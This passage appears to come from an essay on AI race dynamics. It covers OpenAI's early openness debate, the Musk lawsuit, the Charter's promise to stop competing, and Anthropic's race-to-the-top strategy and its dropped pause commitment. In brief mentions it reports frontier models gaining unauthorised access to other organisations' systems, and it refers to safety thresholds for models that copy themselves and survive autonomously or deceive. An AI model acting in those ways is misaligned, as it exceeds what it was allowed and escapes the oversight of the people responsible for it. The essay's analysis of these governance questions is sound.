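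Musk and Altman wanted AI to be widely distributed, and they explained why to the journalist Steven Levy at OpenAI's launch, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Musk said that, between many AIs and a small number, "probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI's work would also help an evil user, a "Dr. Evil". Altman compared the situation to human society, where most people are good and together they contain the rest. He thought many AIs were more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else" was to keep the world safe, because nothing could counteract that AI if it went wrong.

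This is a balance-of-power theory, and it holds only if several things are true. The systems must be about equally capable, as Brockman noted in March 2016 in draft answers for a magazine's fact checker. Their owners must be able to control them, or there is no reason to expect the systems to help the defenders. The defenders must also have time to respond, and no single attack can be so destructive that a response comes too late.

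Publishing research doesn't guarantee even the first of these. Google had far more computers than most of the people who might download OpenAI's code. Altman also told Levy that anyone who repurposed the work would not have to share the result. A large company could therefore add OpenAI's discoveries to its own secret ones and stay ahead.

Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who noted that OpenAI promised "a good outcome for all" and asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" Altman's June plan had left that decision to a board of five.

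### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Six days after the launch, Alexander argued that openness would let the most careless developer in the world set the pace. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do and would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good's side, giving it the advantage. Publishing everything would remove that advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good was still testing.

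Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because there would then be many roughly equal systems and it would matter who owned them. He thought the approach would fail in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human in about a month, because there would be hardly any time in which many people owned comparable systems. He thought it would also fail if nobody had solved the problem of control, because it would make little difference whether someone malicious or anyone else had the AI if no one could really use it.

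He also doubted that concentrated control was bad enough to justify the risk. He wrote that governments break up monopolies and that the United States mostly failed to exploit the years when only it had nuclear weapons. If an AI could defeat an army before the government noticed, takeoff would have to be very fast, and he thought it would then be foolish to give the research to everyone. If a company secretly gained that much power, he would rather have constitutional government, but he still thought company rule would be far better than extinction. This half of his case is weaker, because someone who considers permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction, or much more likely, could accept everything he says about Dr. Amoral and still want AI widely distributed.

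Alexander's conclusion was gloomier than his argument required. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying, and he wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a gamble by Dr. Good to get far enough ahead to allow some safety research.

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is concealed in the court documents sent Musk a link to the post and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised the objection that, if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and a hard takeoff occurs, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has enough hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally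 OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Of the founders' emails from 2015 and 2016, this one comes closest to expressing the worry about careless competition. Its plan answers part of Alexander's objection, since a lab that stops publishing in time doesn't give Dr. Amoral the final design. But somebody has to recognise when AI is close, and there would be little warning in a hard takeoff. Everything published before then also helps competitors catch up. Most seriously, if OpenAI keeps the last steps to itself, it gives up the balance of power when the theory depends on it. Other people won't have systems equal to OpenAI's, and the world will have to trust OpenAI instead of Google.

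The reply also differs from what the public had heard. Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". The founders had never been so categorical in private. In his June plan, Altman expected a continuing discussion about what to publish, and by March 2016 Brockman was preparing to tell the press that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. A later statement on OpenAI's website, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, describes the mission as building safe AGI and spreading its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The launch text had promised to distribute AI itself, but OpenAI could distribute the benefits while keeping the system secret.

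Other writers soon separated kinds of openness that the founders had treated together. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to give future generations equal weight. He was more worried about openness in source code, science and possibly capability. In a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he warned that it could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that no one could take precautions and still win. OpenAI had just adopted a policy of openness, and this fear does not appear in its founding documents. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique, added that OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor.

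Openness had defenders as well. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted public opinion to turn against large secret AI projects. Replying to Alexander, he first argued that if the first human-level AI needs a very large amount of computing, a lone Dr. Amoral can't do much with a downloaded design. Large companies and governments still could, and OpenAI's founders had originally been worried about a large company. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and thought that many people were right to fear concentrating the power to build AGI and choose its values.

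### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his lawsuit he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity by turning it into a profit-making business. Fortune (2026) reports that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two of the 26 claims in his complaint. He sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm.

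Three of OpenAI's founders gave similar accounts of why they had started it, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google and had deliberately chosen a nonprofit "for the public good" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). He told the court he hadn't objected to a for-profit arm as long as it stayed subordinate to the nonprofit, capped its profits and closed once AGI was "figured out".

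Brockman testified that the technology was bigger than any corporation or individual, that the mission had always come first for him, and that it was Musk who sought sole control. He recalled Musk saying that people "needed to know he was in charge". He and Sutskever had attributed nearly the same words to Musk in their 2017 letter, so his account predates the trial. Altman said, as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions.

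The testimony about motives matches emails the men wrote before they had any legal dispute, although each man had a strong interest in having his account believed and was testifying a decade later. Each side accused the other of becoming the danger that OpenAI was supposed to prevent.

The worry about competition and safety came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who was not a founder of OpenAI. Testifying for Musk's side at $5,000 an hour, he told the court that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that he also described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", and fairly notes that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken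 a particular promise.

Russell had gone further in pre-trial testimony in December 2025. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the head of Google DeepMind shared his concerns and had described a race that the company "couldn't pull out of". The account is second-hand, but if Russell reported it correctly, the man whose victory OpenAI's founders had feared also felt trapped by the competition.

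Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of this subject out of the courtroom, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also observed that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company "in the exact same space". Musk gave the rivalry with Google as his reason for founding a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers cited the same rivalry, arguing that OpenAI had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind.

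### A verdict about a deadline

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict as her own and dismissed the claims. SFist (2026) reports that a claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor, had aided the alleged breach failed for the same reason. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar.

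The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*). The verdict is not a finding that OpenAI kept those promises, or that it never made them.

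Even a decision on the merits would have left out much of what the founders wrote about safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* covers the ruling that sent the case to trial. In it, the judge called the evidence unclear and listed the two conditions Musk says he attached to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Neither condition required safety precautions. Musk's claim about open source is also hard to reconcile with his "Yup" of January 2016.

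Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. DW reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, because whether Musk sued in time is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Musk has separate claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, though *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) notes that the judge has been sceptical.

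## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and what became of it

By 2017, OpenAI's founders doubted that a charity could pay for the computers it would need to keep up with Google. They failed to agree on who would control a for-profit company, and Musk left. In April 2018, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first. It has not withdrawn that promise, but the Charter's legal position is now weaker, and OpenAI's latest statement of principles leaves the promise out.

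### The cost of keeping up

During the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails from this period to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computer cluster a lab needed to be competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger. He explained that until recently, a big cluster had only let a company run more experiments at once, which helped little, so a university lab could compete with Google. Now a big cluster could run a single experiment 100 times as large in about the same time.

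On 12 July he listed four things OpenAI needed to do to build safe AGI, none of which concerned safety research. It had to have the best results in the field each year, go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 processors. OpenAI's extra processors would cost at most $12 million, but spending would have to grow exponentially every year, and he thought AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware.

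Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and later a government project, dated "??". The two men treated the risk of theft as a reason to change what kind of organisation OpenAI was, though it is mainly a reason for better security.

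### The dispute over control

Musk wanted to be chief executive of the new company and to own 50% to 60% of it. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he imagined a board of about 16 on which he would have a quarter of the votes. The disagreement was therefore about whether his control would be temporary.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended. Musk had told them their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that resigning wouldn't restrain him once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter far more than any individual. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind,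 and thought it made no sense to respond by creating a company where Musk could do the same.

The letter also criticized Altman, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Its writers admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced them too, and that this was why they hadn't pressed the question of control. Altman's June 2015 plan had tried to rule out this kind of incentive.

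Musk answered nine minutes later: "Discussions are over." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and running costs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive.

By 31 January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he forwarded advice from Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's car company, Tesla, that OpenAI should join Tesla and live off its revenue. Karpathy also warned in the email, which is among the court documents, that a lab that can't seriously compete but still publishes its research might make things worse, because Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. OpenAI's staff didn't want to work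 at Tesla, and Musk resigned in February. OpenAI said at the time that he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla, an explanation that The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* finds highly sanitised in light of the emails. In December, Musk wrote that without dramatic change, OpenAI had a "0%" chance of being relevant compared with Google.

### Brockman on racing and safety

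Brockman's reply to Musk on the night of 31 January is the clearest private statement of the worry about careless competition. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also wanted it to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that communist rule would be preferable to nuclear war. He wrote, "We're not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race." In the terms of the 2013 model, he was promising low enmity, meaning that OpenAI would rather lose to a safe rival than risk a disaster.

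The same email contained a plan for competing much harder. Within three years OpenAI would build custom hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field, and by the end of 2020 it would have 900 staff. Brockman reconciled the two aims by predicting that OpenAI would solve safety, at least broadly, within those three years. He was too optimistic. In 2023 Altman wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful.

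Restraint was useful to OpenAI as well. Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and listed staying a nonprofit and working on safety among the ways to keep it. When the founders discussed giving up nonprofit status, Musk had also thought it "absolutely vital" not to lose the "moral high ground", according to notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. A reputation for restraint helps with recruitment and fundraising long before anyone has to stop competing, so a company can benefit from promising to stop even if it never does.

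### The clause, phrase by phrase

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine." In the published text, OpenAI worried that "late-stage" work on AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

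In theory, such a promise could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The runner-up in the 2013 model is dangerous because it minds losing. A team that would rather help a careful leader has an enmity of 0 towards it, so the leader can choose complete safety even with a tiny lead. In the worked example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, this would cut the risk from 70% to zero. But the leader would have to believe the promise, and there is little in its wording to rely on.

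"Late-stage" limits the promise to the end of the race. Before then, OpenAI may compete as hard as it likes.

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and OpenAI named nobody to decide whether a competitor met those terms. By default the decision fell to OpenAI, which would lose its own chance of winning if the competitor succeeded. OpenAI would also have to judge from outside, since a company's real precautions are hard to see without access to its staff and records. Seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed with Musk that the head of DeepMind could become an AGI dictator. If they still believed that, they would probably not have called DeepMind, the competitor they worried about most, value-aligned.

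Whether a rival "comes close to building AGI before we do" depends on what AGI is and on how far OpenAI has got. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could argue for years about how autonomous a system must be and which work counts. A rival that is close to building AGI also doesn't meet the condition if OpenAI is just as close.

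OpenAI said only that a typical condition "might be" the two-year test. The chance of success has to be forecast, and a small disagreement between forecasters would change the answer. If the chance is the same each year, it passes 50% over two years once it exceeds about 29% a year. A forecast of 25% a year gives 44% over two years, so OpenAI would keep competing, while a forecast of 35% gives 58%, so it would stop. OpenAI didn't say whose forecast would count, or whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely.

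OpenAI could keep building AI under its promise to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It could lend the other project staff or computers, or merge with it, while continuing to compete with everyone else. The case-by-case agreements would also need the other project's consent.

Nobody outside OpenAI had a clear right to enforce the clause, and rivals weren't parties to it. OpenAI's board could order compliance, and a state attorney general could sue if the directors violated the charity's purpose, but a court would have to apply terms OpenAI had left undefined.

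Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. A company can consistently hold both positions if it plans to compete until the last stage and then stop. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman later describing the goal in that spirit: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". This is difficult in practice because, to stay at the cutting edge, a lab has to raise money from people who expect it to win, and those people have the most to lose when the clause would apply.

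### From a capped profit to a public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, also in the court documents, explained that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars and hadn't been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. The draft also went further than the Charter by saying that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing.

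This structure gave the Charter its strongest legal position. The company's operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, provided that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Any investor who objected to OpenAI helping a rival would therefore already have agreed that the Charter came first.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It planned to license some of its pre-AGI technology instead. Three years later it released ChatGPT. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market. Willison reports that this provision appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

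People inside OpenAI took the stop-and-assist clause seriously and thought it might be dropped. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes press reporting that Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included preserving the clause.

In his 2023 essay, Altman defended the clause as one of three features of OpenAI's structure that he said aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The others were the limit on investors' returns and a nonprofit that could override commercial interests. He argued that the limit removed the temptation to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But a limit of 100 times the investment has no effect until investors have made an enormous profit, which weakens this argument.

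OpenAI gave up the second of these features and much of the third. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and a separate nonprofit devoted to causes such as health care and education. In a letter to California's attorney general, it justified its changes of structure partly by pointing to intense competition (OpenAI (2025)). The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to parts of the plan, and the version completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit with more power than OpenAI had proposed.

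| | Legal form | Investors' returns | Legal position of the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2018** | Nonprofit | None | A public statement of the charity's principles |
| **2019 to 2025** | Company run by the nonprofit | Capped | Ahead of profit in the company's operating agreement |
| **Since October 2025** | Public benefit corporation whose directors the nonprofit appoints | Uncapped | A condition of the attorneys general, outside the certificate of incorporation |

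### Whether the clause still binds anyone

The attorneys general preserved the Charter, which the restructuring plan didn't mention. Delaware made it a condition that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News (2025)). A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the change.

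Sources disagree on whether the stop-and-assist commitment is binding. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, describes it as still binding. Not For Private Gain points out that it would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. The documents favour the more cautious view. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC [the new company] will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before it approves a change to the company's official mission, but the agreement doesn't list changes to the Charter among those that require notice. It identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't say whether OpenAI may edit the text there. Either attorney general could probably take OpenAI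 to court for abandoning the Charter altogether, but it would be much harder to prove that a particular rival had triggered the clause.

Another part of the settlement may give the clause more force. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If helping a careful rival counts as a safety decision, the directors couldn't refuse on the grounds that it would cost investors money. Investors could have a lot to lose, since Claims Journal (2026) puts OpenAI's value at more than $500 billion. But Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue.

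The nonprofit that would have to insist on this isn't very independent. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. One of the other two is Christiano, the alignment researcher, who joined in September 2026. The nonprofit also owns 26% of the company and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this may give it a reason to prefer speed.

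### "Safely" and the principles of 2026

OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared when OpenAI restructured. The change is easy to overstate, because the Charter gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without "safely", and OpenAI quoted that mission in its letter of May 2025, before the restructuring. The new wording in the filings therefore matches the Charter's older wording. The Charter still commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

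*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, was a bigger departure. Its five headings are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains no promise to stop competing or to assist a rival, and it doesn't mention the Charter. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the clause.

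In the passage closest to the clause, Altman predicted periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than the clause because it doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular action or to giving up its own project. But it is broader, since it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead of or level with its rivals, where the clause has no effect.

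Altman still warned against a few companies controlling superintelligence. In 2015, OpenAI's founders had responded to that danger by creating another lab to counterbalance Google. Altman now proposed giving as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that this is compatible with OpenAI remaining a central provider.

The Charter nevertheless remains on OpenAI's website, and the agreements with the two states still refer to it. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. It now has two sets of principles, and only the older one contains the clause. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say, in its first annual report on its mission, whether it remains committed to the clause and what it has done to prepare to carry it out.

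### Whether the clause already applies

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. Anthropic is at the frontier and presents safety as its reason for being there. Some researchers think AGI already exists, and anyone who agrees, or thinks it is very near, should give a leading lab a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. OpenAI could help another lab without abandoning its mission, because the Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work "aids others to achieve this outcome".

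If OpenAI argued that Anthropic isn't careful enough to qualify because its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, the same standard would count against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models both gained such access, but it considers a similar incident at OpenAI arguably the most serious.

OpenAI has a better reply based on the words "before we do". The clause applies to a rival that gets close first, and OpenAI can say that it is at least as close as Anthropic. It can also argue that the clause suits a race with one clear leader, whereas several companies are now near the front. If OpenAI stood aside, Google and xAI would carry on.

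OpenAI's stopping could reduce the risk even if other competitors remained. Suppose that in the 2013 model, at an enmity of 1, a careful leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of the next team. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which cuts the risk to 60%, and OpenAI's help could widen the lead further. But there would be fewer independent developers of AGI, and so more of the concentrated control that the founders had set out to prevent.

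Read literally, the clause probably doesn't apply yet, because nobody has shown that a qualifying rival is closer to AGI than OpenAI is. On that reading, it is also unlikely to apply later, because OpenAI spends heavily to stay at the cutting edge, and as long as it succeeds, no rival will come close to AGI before it does.

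## The case for competing in order to raise safety standards

OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival is useful only if a careful developer can reach the frontier. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, on the theory that such a developer would make the whole industry safer by competing in it. Anthropic's Claude models are now among the most capable in the world. The company raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as the largest share offering ever.

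The argument starts from the same premise as Altman's first email to Musk, that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part. Altman didn't explain why one more builder would improve the outcome, but Amodei (2026) does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that developers can change the chance of disaster, which depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well makes its own models safer and can also change what other companies do. If it stays out, it leaves the frontier to less careful companies and perhaps to authoritarian states.

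A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive or act on their own to any significant degree, and he thinks studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but a weaker reason to own a company that builds them, since the existing developers could give outsiders access, though they aren't obliged to.

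### How a race to the top would work

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk to help the public and lawmakers oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

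He describes hiring in the most detail. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Careful teams would regain some of that speed if they hired better researchers and won more customers. Suppose both teams regain 40% of it. In the worked example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can still slow down by 0.3 to take precautions, but this now gives a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.3, so the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. If teams regained all the lost speed, they would have no reason to cut corners.

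This works only for precautions that people can see and care about. Hiring is more promising than sales, because an AI researcher choosing an employer knows far more about its precautions than most customers do. But a company that is losing recruits can offer higher salaries, as OpenAI did in 2015 when DeepMind tried to outbid it, instead of improving its precautions. Also, the evidence for a strong hiring effect is Amodei's own testimony, and he has an obvious interest in the strategy's success.

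Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This allows a more cautious version of the strategy, in which a company stays close enough to the frontier to influence others without pushing it forward.

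### Which practices spread

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of published safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had also built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The research organisation GovAI agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these laws.

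Anthropic published its safety policy first, but others were also promoting the idea. Anthropic had drawn on ideas from ARC Evals, an outside testing group now called METR, and the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI's framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish one. Anthropic probably gave the others a model to adapt and showed that a leading company could operate under such a policy. Much of the pressure to adopt one came from governments, so Anthropic's example was one of several causes.

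Competition on safety seems to have the least effect on the companies that most need to improve. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers, which is what a race to the top should produce. But xAI fell from fourth place to seventh overall, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades. A company also has little reason to copy the leader if it rejects the leader's idea of safety. Mistral, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), replied that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

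Standards can also fall together. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the words quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Such a pause could have lost Anthropic its place in the race. The company defined the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

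In October 2024 Anthropic kept the basic commitment but loosened some details. It would test its models thoroughly every six months rather than every three. Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would now prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk.

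The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It did so even though it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic says the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid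 slowing development*, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not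 possible" and would probably need government help.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer at that point make a strong argument that even the most powerful states couldn't steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

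### Whether pausing alone would make the world less safe

The two-lab example shows when Anthropic's argument holds. If both labs hurry, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If one lab is careful on its own, its chance of winning drops to 10%, and the risk falls only slightly, to 37% (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%).

The result changes if the responsible lab is safer than its rival even when it hurries. Suppose its hurried system has a 75% chance of being safe, against 60% for the rival's. If both hurry, the risk is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 40% = 32.5%, which is lower than the 37% if only the responsible lab slowed down. With these numbers, staying in the race is better for the world as long as the lab's hurried system is more than 66% safe. Anthropic's case therefore depends on staying clearly safer than its competitors while keeping up with them, and Anthropic has the strongest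 interest in believing that it does.

The example also leaves out that a leading company might persuade a government to act by pausing and publishing its reasons. Prompting government action was one of the original policy's aims, but Anthropic decided that a pause was unlikely to achieve it because the evidence from its tests was too ambiguous and governments were too reluctant.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The policy did lead Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, so those who concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless went too far. The company could also have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. But a promise to pause is supposed to hold when pausing is hard,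 and Anthropic withdrew this one before it became hard to keep.

### Promises that depend on rivals

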